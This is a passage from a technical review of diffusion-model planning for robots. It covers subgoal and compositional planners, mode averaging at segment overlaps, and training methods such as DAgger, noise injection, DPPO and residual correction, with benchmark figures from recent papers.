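A new plan is only useful if the model can plan far enough ahead to reach the goal. OGBench, a benchmark of simulated goal-reaching tasks, includes Stitch datasets for mazes, which test whether a planner can join short recorded trajectories. Each recorded trajectory covers at most four blocks of the maze, while a test task can require up to 30. In the tests in *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, Decision Diffuser, which generates the whole plan at once, got a simulated ball to its goal in 76% of trials in a medium maze, 32% in a large one and none in a giant one. CompDiffuser, which joins short plans, succeeded in 68% of trials in the giant maze.

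### Why shorter plans limit error

A subgoal is an intermediate state that a shorter plan has to reach. Short plans are more likely to resemble the recordings, and deviations have fewer time steps in which to grow. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by 1.02 and adds 1 mm. The deviation would reach 19 m after 300 steps, but only 8.5 cm after 50. If the planner started a new segment from the observed state every 50 steps, the robot would never be more than 8.5 cm from its current plan.

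Starting a new segment doesn't put the robot back on the original route, though. The segment has to bring it to the next subgoal, so that subgoal must be reachable from where the robot actually is. If the robot can move at most $v$ per step and the segment has $K$ steps, then

$$D(s, g) \le K v$$

must hold, where $D(s,g)$ is the length of the shortest feasible path from the actual state $s$ to the subgoal $g$. With $K = 50$ and $v = 2$ cm, the robot can cover 1 m. If the subgoal was 90 cm from the planned starting point, the robot can have drifted 8.5 cm further away and still arrive on time, but not 17 cm. Obstacles count too, since a subgoal 20 cm away behind a wall may be 3 m away by the shortest path.

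The recordings also need to contain similar short movements from states near $s$. If drift has taken the robot outside the training data, a short plan is no more reliable than a long one. If the subgoal is out of reach, a planner that writes it into the last column of the array won't report this and will probably produce a plan with an impossible jump.

### A coarse plan and a fine plan

Hierarchical Diffuser, published in 2024, divides planning between two diffusion models. The coarse model generates only every $j$-th state of the route. The fine model fixes two consecutive coarse states as the start and end of a short plan and fills in the time steps between them. With $j = 15$, a route of 300 steps needs about 20 coarse states, and the fine model never plans more than 15 steps at once. *Extendable Long-Horizon Planning via Hierarchical Multiscale Diffusion* (Chen, Hamed and colleagues,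 2025) describes this method and extends it to more levels.

In published results, planning at two levels has scored higher than planning at one. Hierarchical Diffuser averaged 139.9 in ball mazes, compared with 119.5 for Diffuser, and 72.5 on kitchen tasks, compared with 54.1. In one large maze with a four-legged robot, it scored 83.6 and Diffuser scored 27.3. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the subgoals.

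The fine model can correct execution drift only if it generates each segment as the robot reaches it, with the observed state in the first column. If it fills in every segment before the robot moves, each segment starts from a planned subgoal, so none of them corrects drift.

Chen and colleagues note that starting from the coarsest planning level often causes detours when the goal is close, so they train a network to choose the starting level from the current state and the goal. They also lengthen the training data by joining short recordings. To find recordings that can be joined, they use a diffusion model to generate a short continuation from the end of one recording. If the continuation passes close enough to the start of another recording, they keep that recording as a candidate and generate a new segment that leads into it. The same test would also be suitable for checking whether a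 subgoal is reachable.

### Skipping time steps

A single model can also plan sparsely, by skipping time steps between the states it predicts. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models on simulated mazes and kitchen tasks in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* and found that skipping steps helped in almost all cases. With a stride of 4, for example, a plan of 32 states covers about 128 time steps instead of 32. As in Decision Diffuser, a separate network, the inverse dynamics model, computes the actions.

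The best planner from this search, Diffusion Veteran, averaged 83.8 on the kitchen tasks and 163.6 in the ball mazes, well above Hierarchical Diffuser on both. Much of the benefit of coarse planning therefore doesn't require a second diffusion model. But the two planners also differ in their networks and in how they select plans, and skipping steps accounts for only part of the gap.

Plans can become too sparse. If a robot moves 5 cm per step, a stride of 15 steps puts 75 cm between planned states. Two neighbouring states can then lie on opposite sides of a thin wall, and nothing in the plan shows how to get round it. Sparse plans work worst for tasks that need quick reactions, such as walking.

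Stambaugh and Rao (2026), in *Mixed-Density Diffuser*, tried larger strides in Diffusion Veteran. On the kitchen tasks, strides of 5 and 6 averaged 87.1 and 86.6, above the published 83.8. In the ball mazes, strides of 17 and 25 averaged 157.3 and 161.1, below the published 163.6. The best stride therefore depends on the task, but the maze scores don't locate a threshold, because the average was higher at 25 than at 17.

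Their own planner places states closer together at the start of the plan. In the kitchen, it uses ten jumps of 4 steps and then 21 jumps of 6, covering 166 steps with 32 states. It averaged 166.3 in the mazes and 87.4 in the kitchen, where it barely beat a uniform stride of 5. Tuning a uniform stride is simpler and gives most of the gain in the kitchen.

### Composing overlapping plans

A coarse model still needs recordings as long as the task. CompDiffuser avoids this by generating many short plans together and making them agree where they overlap. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, divide a route from $s$ to $g$ into $K$ overlapping segments and treat its probability as

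$$p(\tau_{1:K}\mid s,g)\;\propto\; p(\tau_1\mid s,\tau_2)\left[\prod_{k=2}^{K-1}p(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1},\tau_{k+1})\right]p(\tau_K\mid\tau_{K-1},g)$$

CompDiffuser generates every segment with the same network, and each segment depends only on its neighbours. To train the network, Luo and colleagues cut a recorded trajectory into overlapping segments and add the same level of noise to each. The network learns to predict the noise in a segment from that noisy segment and its noisy overlaps with its neighbours. To plan, CompDiffuser starts every segment from noise and denoises them all together, so neighbouring segments influence each other as they form. It then blends the overlaps to produce one trajectory.

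The update order affects how fast information travels between segments. In parallel sampling, each segment uses its neighbours from the previous denoising step, so in a ten-segment plan the start position takes ten steps to influence the last segment. By then the segments may already follow different routes. CompDiffuser therefore updates the segments in order, using the newly updated previous segment each time. Information from the start then reaches the last segment within one denoising step, although information from the goal still moves back one segment per step. Without replanning, updating in order raised the success rate in the giant maze from 45% to 53% for the ball and from 18% to 27% for a four-legged robot.

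The table gives CompDiffuser's results with replanning. GSC, a composition method from 2023, simply averages the predictions of neighbouring segments.

| OGBench task | Best method without diffusion | GSC | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, giant maze | 50% | 29% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot, medium | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 67% | 66% | 86% |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 21% | 20% | 65% |
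| Humanoid, giant | 12% | 5% | 67% |
| Four-legged robot, large, random recordings | 10% | 21% | 27% |

CompDiffuser's lead is largest in the giant mazes, where a plan needs the most segments. The humanoid result may be too high, since two later papers report 44% and 42% for CompDiffuser on the same task. In the recorded data for the last row, the robot changed direction at random every ten steps and rarely left an area of two or three blocks.

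For these results, the planner generated only horizontal positions, and an inverse dynamics model controlled the joints. When the planner also generated joint positions and velocities, success with the four-legged robot in the giant maze fell from 65% to 28%. The number of segments also has to suit the distance. In the giant ball maze, nine or ten segments worked best, and adding more made the route double back to use up the extra time steps.

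Luo and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate along a chain of many segments and make the plan infeasible. These are sampling errors, which are present before the robot moves.

### How two good routes can average into a wall

Suppose a wall stands at sideways position $x = 0$, and the recorded trajectories pass it at $x = +1$ or $x = -1$ equally often. A single diffusion model handles this well. If the current noisy position is $x$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of the clean position is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. At $x = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.38 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.80 when $\sigma = 0.3$. As the noise falls, a sample slightly to one side of the wall therefore settles on the path on that side.

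Now suppose $x$ lies in the overlap between two segments. The rest of the earlier segment already follows the $+1$ route, and the rest of the later one follows the $-1$ route. Their predictions for the overlap stay near $+1$ and $-1$ wherever $x$ currently is. The average prediction is

$$\tfrac12(+1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0$$

and the average push on $x$ is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1-x}{\sigma^2} + \frac{-1-x}{\sigma^2}\right) = -\frac{x}{\sigma^2}$$

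The sampler pulls $x$ towards the wall whichever side it is on, and the pull gets stronger as the noise falls. Each segment is a good plan on its own, but the combined plan goes through the wall, a failure called mode averaging.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the later segment overwrites the overlap, $x$ is $-1$ there but still $+1$ in the earlier segment just before it, so the plan jumps through the wall.

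Longer chains give neighbouring segments more chances to disagree. If the planner chose a side independently for each of ten segments, all nine neighbouring pairs would agree in only one plan out of 512. Conditioning on the neighbours makes agreement much more likely, but even if each pair agreed 95% of the time, only 63% of plans would be consistent throughout. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, sampled 20 CompDiffuser plans for each of five tasks in the giant maze. Depending on the task, only 15% to 60% of the plans avoided the walls.

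### Three remedies from 2026

#### Pushing the plan towards realistic routes

Refining Compositional Diffusion (RCD), a method by Lee and colleagues, uses the re-noising test to guide denoising. In the wall example, a position at 0 tends to come back near $+1$ or $-1$, which gives a large restoration error, while a position at $+1$ comes back almost unchanged. At each denoising step, RCD follows a gradient that reduces both this error and a penalty for disagreement between neighbouring segments where they overlap.

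In the giant maze, the method reached 100% success with the ball and 89% with the four-legged robot. The restoration error alone gave 95% and 79%, and the overlap penalty alone gave 59% and 56%. The overlap penalty alone likely did worse in part because two segments can also match at a position inside the wall.

The restoration error is only a proxy for how probable a plan is. Lee and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of the errors over all noise levels is an upper bound on the plan's improbability, but RCD uses one noise level at a time. The finished plan still needs a separate check against a map.

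#### Letting a segment move its own boundary

In *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trace the inconsistency to a missing term in the update. A segment's prediction depends on the boundary states it shares with its neighbours. When the segment's interior differs from that prediction, CompDiffuser corrects the interior but doesn't use the difference to correct the boundary. As a result, its updates generally don't follow the gradient of any single measure of plan quality.

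Their method, ECD, defines such a measure, an energy that adds up the mismatches in all the segments:

$$E(x) = \sum_k \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert x_k - \mu_k(b_k)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_k$ is the part of the plan that segment $k$ predicts, $b_k$ is its boundary, and $\mu_k(b_k)$ is the prediction given that boundary. Lowering this energy changes both $x_k$ and $b_k$.

In the wall example, suppose the interior is at $+1$ and the boundary is at $-0.1$, with $\sigma = 0.5$. If the prediction follows the $\tanh$ formula, it is $-0.38$, so the mismatch is 1.38. CompDiffuser would pull the interior towards $-0.38$. ECD would do the same, but it would also push the boundary towards $+1$. The strength of this push is the mismatch times the slope of the prediction (about 3.4), divided by $\sigma^2$, which comes to about 19. If the boundary were already at $-1$, the slope would be close to zero and the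 push would almost vanish. In this simplified case, the push helps only while the route is still undecided. That fits an example from Sun and colleagues, in which ECD's plan settled on one route much earlier in the denoising than CompDiffuser's.

ECD adds this correction to CompDiffuser's usual update instead of replacing it, so the combined update may still not follow the gradient of a single energy.

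#### Starting neighbours from similar noise

MCDC leaves the denoising alone and changes only the initial noise. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* builds each segment's noise from a part common to all segments, parts common to each pair of neighbours, and a private part. The weights keep each segment's noise a standard Gaussian, as the network expects, but make neighbours start out alike. If the side a segment chooses depended only on the sign of one noise value, two neighbours with correlation $\chi$ would agree with probability

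$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\chi$$

With the paper's main settings, $\chi$ is 0.55 between two segments in the middle of the chain, which raises their chance of agreement from 50% to 69%. A ten-segment plan would still have several conflicts if nothing else coordinated the segments, so the coupling only supplements the conditioning. Using only the common part of the noise lowered success in both giant mazes, so the noise shared between neighbours matters most.

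#### Comparing the three

The table gives success rates with replanning in the giant mazes. Each paper has its own CompDiffuser baseline, and these baselines differ by up to nine points, so the fair comparison is each method's gain over the baseline in its own paper.

| Method | What it changes | Ball | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCD | Guides every denoising step | 69% → 100% | 67% → 89% |
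| ECD | Corrects segment boundaries | 77% → 84% | 72% → 82% |
| MCDC | Couples the initial noise | 68.0% → 77.6% | 65.2% → 76.6% |

RCD has by far the largest gains. It also planned faster than CompDiffuser, in about 5 seconds instead of 8 or 9, because it processes all the segments in parallel. ECD took about as long as CompDiffuser for the ball but roughly 25 seconds instead of 17 for the four-legged robot. Its 10-point gain with the robot comes from three runs whose results varied widely, so it could be due to chance. MCDC adds almost no computation and can be combined with other methods. Adding it to CDGS, a slower planner that searches among many candidate plans, raised success with the ball from 71.6% to 83.4%.

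These remedies make segments consistent with each other, but they can't produce a movement that the short-range model never learned. If the recordings contain no movement through a doorway, a plan that has to go through it will be bad even if its segments are consistent.

### Searching a graph before denoising

Neighbouring segments can agree everywhere and still lead into a dead end. Hassidof, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Plan First, Diffuse Later*, leave the choice of route to an ordinary graph search and use diffusion only for the movement. Their planner, XDiffuser, works as follows:

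1. Sample several hundred recorded states as the nodes of a graph.
2. Use a learned estimate of travel time to connect each node to its nearest neighbours, leaving out connections that would take too long.
3. Add the start and goal, find the shortest path, and keep a waypoint about every 12 time steps.
4. Run CompDiffuser with guidance that pulls the plan towards each waypoint around its expected time.

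The pull toward the graph path is soft, so the plan can round off a corner that the path cuts too closely. The length of the graph path also determines the number of segments.

| Task | CompDiffuser | XDiffuser | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large, random recordings | 27% | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 65% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 86% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
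| Four-legged robot, medium | 96% | 93.0% | 98.1% |

The increase from 27% to 98.5% is the largest gain from subgoals in any of these papers, but most of it seems to come from the graph. GAS reached 94.2% without diffusion by searching a graph and then following the path with a learned policy. The scores for CompDiffuser and GAS come from their own papers.

The robot still needs a good way to follow a path found on the graph. When Hassidof and colleagues connected the graph's waypoints with straight lines and gave these to the inverse dynamics model, the robot succeeded in 77% of trials in the large maze but only 6% in the giant one. The lines passed close to walls and turned sharply, and small tracking errors built up. Diffusion produced smoother paths that the robot could follow. GAS shows that a strong tracking policy can work in place of diffusion.

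The graph has costs of its own:

- **Coverage.** With 500 nodes and 10 neighbours per node, success in the large maze was 0%, probably because the graph lacked a complete route. With 20 neighbours per node, it was 90%.
- **One-way moves.** The travel-time estimate is the same in both directions, so the graph can't represent a drop that the robot can go down but not climb.
- **Changes since the recordings.** A newly closed door still looks open unless someone removes that connection.
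- **Easy tasks.** In the medium maze, success fell by three points, possibly because the waypoints constrained a planner that was already reliable.

XDiffuser's search is faster than searching inside the denoising process, as CDGS does. CDGS took about ten times as long on the same hardware.

### When a wrong subgoal does more harm than drift

Suppose a robot has 300 steps to cross a building in six segments, and it drifts 8 cm in each segment. At 2 cm per step, correcting the drift takes about four steps per segment. If the first subgoal instead lies 40 steps down a dead-end corridor, the robot follows its plan accurately to the end and has to come back, a detour of 80 steps. If it has only 60 steps to spare, it fails. Replanning whenever the robot is too far from its planned state wouldn't help, because it stays close to that state throughout.

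The harm is even greater if the robot can't go back. A car that takes the wrong motorway exit may lose several minutes, but a robot arm that puts a heavy box on top of the part it needs next may not be able to finish the task. In such cases, the planner should use more computation to choose an early subgoal than to plan the movement towards it.

Drift matters more when the route is obvious and the movement must be precise. A robot fitting a peg into a hole may have only one sensible subgoal and a tolerance of 1 mm. Adding subgoals won't help unless the robot can measure and correct its position at each one.

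Seo and Park (2026), in *ChronoForest*, measured how much keeping an early decision lengthens the route when a four-legged robot has to visit three waypoints in the giant maze. Their planner first chooses an order from learned travel-time estimates, which become less reliable over long distances, and revises it as it finds real connections between the waypoints. In cases selected because the first order was clearly wrong, keeping that order gave an average route length of 181.8, about 6% longer than the 172.2 from revising it. The true map allowed a length of 170.2. The difference between keeping and revising the order would probably be smaller in cases that weren't selected this way.

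Revising the order took no longer than keeping it, but planning still took about 92 seconds. Searching all the connections took 127 seconds. On the ordinary task with one goal, the planner succeeded in 99.5% of trials in the giant maze. A single bad early choice is much harder to recover from on a long route. When the planner sampled only one short plan at each point of the search, its success rate dropped to 18% in the giant maze, compared with 94% in the medium maze.

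For most long tasks, it is safer to fix only the next subgoal. When the robot reaches it, the planner can check from the observed state whether the following one is still reachable, and replan the remaining subgoals if it isn't. The planner should also compare the estimated time to the goal with the estimate made at the previous subgoal. If a 50-step segment hasn't reduced that estimate by roughly 50 steps, the subgoal may have been wrong even though the robot reached it exactly.

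## Training the planner to recover from deviations

Replanning and subgoals help only if the model produces good plans from the states the robot actually reaches. Recordings of skilled demonstrators often fail to teach this, because they seldom reach states they need to recover from. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planner. Because the planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, the program never saw what to do when it stood right against one, and it often got stuck there.

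More demonstrations of the same kind add little. In *From Imitation to Refinement*, Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion policy to attach a table leg in simulation, and its success rate levelled off at about 80% even with 100,000 demonstrations. A trained controller generated those demonstrations, so the success rate might level off at a different point with human demonstrations.

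### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples by letting the learner make mistakes:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

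In early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time so a poor policy doesn't spend the whole run in useless states. At the end, the builder keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and Bagnell's older bound on the loss from imitation errors grows with the square of the task length $T$. For DAgger, the bound is roughly

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states the learner visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With an error rate of 0.001 and a cost of 5 steps per mistake, the bound is 0.5 steps for a task of 100 steps and 1 for a task of 200, compared with 10 and 40 under the older bound. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Like the older bound, this one says little about continuous robot actions.

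Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A human expert demonstrated the steering, and a simple controller learned to steer from the game image. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples. With ordinary imitation, extra laps by the expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

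For a diffusion policy, step 3 is harder because the training target is a whole sequence of actions. A practical solution is for the expert to take over and finish the task. Zeng and colleagues did this in their correction experiment, which fixed missed insertions but not hovering. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) presents a method for training action-chunking diffusion policies on corrections.

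### Disturbing the expert

DAgger puts an unreliable policy in control of the robot. Noise injection leaves the expert in control and disturbs the robot instead:

1. The expert observes the state and commands an action.
2. The program adds a small random disturbance, and the robot executes the result.
3. The program records the state and the action the expert intended.

Suppose a driver steers straight ahead and the noise turns the wheel slightly left. The car drifts 5 cm, and the driver steers right to correct it. If the training data records the driver's intended actions instead of the executed ones, the policy learns the correction but not the random left turn.

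After each batch of demonstrations, *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) compares the learner's actions with the expert's and sets the covariance of the noise to match the differences, so if the learner errs mostly sideways, the noise pushes mostly sideways. On a simulated humanoid, this noise lowered the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the demonstrator. With demonstrations from four people, DART improved a real robot's performance by an average of 62% over plain imitation on a task that required pushing objects aside to reach a target.

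#### Why simple noise can be enough

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the noise doesn't have to depend on the learner. Their theorem covers robots that are unstable without control, for which Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds rule out any remedy that leaves the demonstrations unchanged. It assumes that the demonstrator can stabilise the robot and that the dynamics and policies are smooth. If half the recordings contain noise of size $\sigma$ and half are clean, then

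$$J_{\text{traj}} \;\le\; \frac{K\,T}{\sigma^2}\,J_{\text{demo}}$$

where the on-expert error $J_{\text{demo}}$ covers both kinds of recording and $K$ doesn't depend on the task length. The trajectory error can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the task, but not exponentially. More noise lowers the bound, up to a limit set by the smoothness of the system.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's errors and the injected noise both enter through the actions. Near the demonstrated path, a deviation $\delta_t$ develops approximately as

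$$\delta_{t+1} = (A_t + B_tK_t)\,\delta_t + B_t\,\sigma z_t$$

$A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the next state depends on the current state and action, $K_t$ is the demonstrator's reaction to a deviation, and $z_t$ is the noise. Suppose the noise adds an independent error of 1 mm per step in each of two directions. At each step, the demonstrator leaves 90% of a deviation uncorrected in the first direction and 10% in the second. The recorded states then spread by about 2.3 mm in the first direction and 1.0 mm in the second. The training data therefore cover the widest range of deviations in the direction where the learner's own errors would build up most.

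Adding noise to the actions gives no examples of recovering from deviations in directions the actions can't reach. If the system is nonlinear, the learner's errors can cause deviations in those directions too, but these are proportional to the square of the original deviation, so they stay small near the path. An outside disturbance, such as someone bumping the table, may however move the object in a way that no noise in the arm's commands would have produced.

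#### Why some demonstrations must stay clean

Zhang and colleagues use the system $x' = x + a$, in which the demonstrator always commands $a = -x$, to show why clean runs are needed. Without noise, the system reaches zero in one step and stays there. If every disturbance has length $\sigma$, each noisy run lands at distance $\sigma$ from zero at every step, and never at zero. A policy can therefore match all the noisy recordings and still command the wrong action at zero, where it would spend nearly all its time in normal use. A single clean run would reveal this error. Without one, the error can be proportional to $\sigma^2$, so a builder who trained only on noisy runs would have to keep the noise very small.

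#### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated human-like robot. The demonstrators were trained controllers, and the learners were small ordinary networks, not diffusion models. Each demonstration lasted up to 300 time steps, and half of the demonstrations included injected noise. DAgger and DART used the same number of demonstrations but split them into five rounds, with retraining after each, while noise injection collected all its data at once.

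On HalfCheetah, large enough noise raised the reward well above that of plain imitation, to about the level of DAgger and DART. The share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. When Zhang and colleagues recorded the executed actions instead of the intended ones, strong noise ruined the policy. On Humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DAgger's poor early runs and DART's overly aggressive shaping of the noise. The Humanoid comparison has no error bars, so we can't tell how much of the difference could be due to chance.

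Noise also helped in the tool-hanging task, but it conflicts with long action chunks. The demonstrator's tenth action depends on nine disturbances that haven't happened when the policy predicts it, so many of the corrections look random to a planner that predicts 32 actions. Human demonstrators may also change how they act when the robot shakes, which the theory doesn't account for.

### Teaching the planner how actions should change

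If a numerical solver produces the demonstrations, it can also supply corrections without anyone disturbing the robot. Some solvers calculate feedback gains along with the best path. These gains measure how much the best action would change if the state changed slightly. In *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies*, Le Hellard, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues (2026) use Sobolev training to train a diffusion policy on both the path and the gains.

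In the earlier example of a robot that should stay on a straight line, four different reactions to a deviation had the same training loss. If the solver also provides a gain, here a change in action of −0.5 cm for each centimetre of deviation, only the policy that corrects half of each deviation has zero loss. Since each action halves the deviation, the next two planned actions should change by −0.25 and −0.125 cm per centimetre of the original deviation. The gains therefore determine how the whole plan should respond.

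At each noise level, the network estimates the clean plan as $\hat\tau^0$, and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \tau^0-\hat\tau^0\rVert^2 \;+\; w\,\left\lVert v^\top\frac{\partial \tau^0}{\partial s} - v^\top\frac{\partial \hat\tau^0}{\partial s}\right\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the observed state, $w$ sets the weight of the second term, and $v$ is a random direction. Comparing the derivatives along one random direction at a time avoids calculating all of them, but an epoch still takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Matching the derivatives only at the end of the whole denoising process didn't work.

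Le Hellard and colleagues compared diffusion policies with and without the extra term on a simulated robot arm, a quadrotor and a pendulum, using five random seeds and 50 test cases for each. The Sobolev policy usually needed 5 to 10 times fewer trajectories to match the solver's average cost. It learned to swing up a pendulum from three trajectories, which the ordinary policy never did. The ordinary policy sometimes flew the quadrotor straight into an obstacle after a small deviation, while the Sobolev policy adjusted smoothly.

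The policy still needed feedback. On a double pendulum, where a cost above 200 meant complete failure, the average cost was 31.7 when the policy replanned after every action, 33.5 after every nine actions, and 85.1 after every twelve.

The method needs a solver that supplies gains, and in these tests the solver required a differentiable model of the dynamics. Human demonstrations don't include gains. A gain is valid only for small deviations, and it can give the wrong correction where contact begins or ends, because the best action may change abruptly there.

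### Learning from the planner's own runs

Reinforcement learning needs no expert to supply corrections. The robot tries the task and receives a reward, and training makes the actions from successful runs more likely. Standard methods need the probability that the policy gave to each action. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) explains that this probability is impractical to calculate for a diffusion policy because many denoising paths can lead to the same action.

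Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, solved this by treating every denoising step as a decision of its own. Each step draws its output from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its probability is easy to calculate. Their method, DPPO, follows the gradient

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \mathcal N\!\left(a_t^{i-1};\,\mu_\theta(a_t^{i},s_t,i),\,\sigma_i^2 I\right)A_t^i\right]$$

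where $a_t^i$ is the action sequence at noise level $i$. The advantage $A_t^i$ measures how much better the run went than expected, with less weight on the noisier steps. If a policy usually succeeds from some state 40% of the time and this run succeeds, the advantage before weighting is 0.6, and training makes the denoising steps that led there more likely. DPPO uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

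Often only the last denoising steps, such as 10 out of 20, need retraining. The policy needs fresh noise during training to discover new actions. When Ren and colleagues used DDIM, they turned this noise off for testing.

In the DPPO table-leg experiment, a diffusion policy first learned from 50 human demonstrations in simulation. DPPO then fine-tuned it there with a reward for completing each stage. On a real arm, without any real training data, the policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials (95% interval roughly 58% to 92%). A policy with simple Gaussian actions, also fine-tuned with PPO, reached 88% in simulation but moved jerkily on the real arm and failed every trial. The fine-tuned diffusion policy also showed more corrective behaviour. For example, it realigned a badly placed leg before letting go, while the policy before fine-tuning pushed a misaligned leg down and toppled it.

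Ren and colleagues suggest that DPPO works well because its random variations stay close to the demonstrations. For the same reason, it may not find a recovery that looks nothing like the demonstrations. *D2PPO* (2025) adds a loss term to DPPO, and *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) applies policy gradients to flow policies.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already has. Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues cite evidence that large models can forget earlier skills. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to prevent one such problem in a flow-matching robot model. Repeating the old tests after each round of fine-tuning is therefore worthwhile.

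### Correcting the plan at every time step

A residual controller leaves the original planner unchanged and adds a small correction to each action:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{plan}} + a_t^{\text{correction}}$$

In ResiP, which Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues built, a diffusion policy executes 8 actions from each plan at 10 Hz. At every time step, a small second network receives the current state and the next planned action, and outputs a correction to that action. Its corrections start near zero, and it learns through PPO in simulation, with a reward only when two parts fit together. The robot keeps the consistency of a longer plan but can react within 0.1 seconds.

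The table shows success rates over 1,024 simulated runs per setting. The diffusion policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task. The parts started within 1.5 cm of their usual positions in the easier setting and within 5 cm in the harder one.

| Task | Diffusion policy, 1.5 cm | With corrections, 1.5 cm | Diffusion policy, 5 cm | With corrections, 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table leg | 54% | 98% | 26% | 76% |
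| Round table | 12% | 94% | 4% | 77% |
| Lamp | 7% | 97% | 2% | 70% |

On the round-table task, 10,000 demonstrations raised the plain diffusion policy's success rate to only 56%. DAgger, with ResiP as the expert, reached 71%. Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the lack of feedback within each chunk. Their test with random forces supports this. When the forces moved the parts during a run, success fell by 12 percentage points for the method that made corrections at every step and by 19 to 26 points for the methods that executed whole chunks.

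The corrections helped less when the base plan was badly wrong. In 75 runs of the harder round-table task, they eliminated failures from imprecise handling of the table leg, which had made up 40% of the diffusion policy's failures. A larger share of the remaining failures then came from parts that the base policy couldn't reach.

ResiP also needs exact object positions, which a real robot usually lacks. The real arm therefore used a camera-based diffusion policy trained on ResiP's successful runs and 40 real demonstrations. It completed the table-leg task in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 for a policy trained on the real demonstrations alone. However, the camera-based policy went back to executing actions in chunks, so it learned from ResiP's corrected movements but lost its fast feedback.

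Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, trained a residual controller directly on a real humanoid. Their algorithm reuses old runs many times, which cut the experience needed on a simulated task from 40 million steps to 200,000. The robot's success rate at picking up a woolly ball rose from 14% to 64% after 134 practice runs, or about 15 minutes of movement. Its success rate at passing a package between its hands rose from 23% to 64% after 343 runs. The base policy was not a diffusion model, but the method uses only the policy's output actions, so it could also work with a diffusion model. People still had to reset the scene and mark each success, and force limits and collision checks protected the robot.

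### Choosing a method

| Method | Expert time | Simulator | Risk while collecting data | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | High, with new corrections every round | Optional | High on a real robot, because the learner makes mistakes | Mistakes the expert can't correct, and states the learner hasn't yet reached |
| Noise injection | About the same as ordinary demonstrations | Not needed | Low if the noise is small | Large deviations and outside disturbances |
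| Sobolev training | None, if a solver produces the data | Needs a model of the dynamics | None on the robot | Abrupt contact, large deviations and errors in the model |
| DPPO | Initial demonstrations and a reward | Needed in practice | Confined to simulation | Differences from reality, and dangers the reward ignores |
| Residual correction | Initial demonstrations and a reward | Needed for ResiP, but not for the humanoid | Limited by the size of the corrections | Bad routes and distant states |

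For a robot arm with human demonstrators and no good simulator, noise injection is a sensible first choice because it needs only one round of data collection. The noise must be safe for the task, so if the robot has to carry a full cup near a table edge, training may require an empty cup or a wider table. If the remaining failures are small misalignments and a good simulator is available, residual correction has the strongest evidence. If the planner chooses bad routes, DAgger or full fine-tuning is more suitable, because small corrections won't fix a bad route.

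The choice of reward also affects safety. A reward for finishing the task is the same whether a run clears a person by 1 cm or 50 cm. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues found that policies trained without a fixed base policy became faster but too aggressive for real use. Penalising near misses during training can help, but a learned policy may still choose a dangerous action in a state its training didn't cover.

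## Keeping the executed trajectory within safety limits

Even when a plan meets every safety limit, the robot may violate one if it can't follow the plan. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 6 m from a wall, and its plan brings it to a stop after 5 m. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

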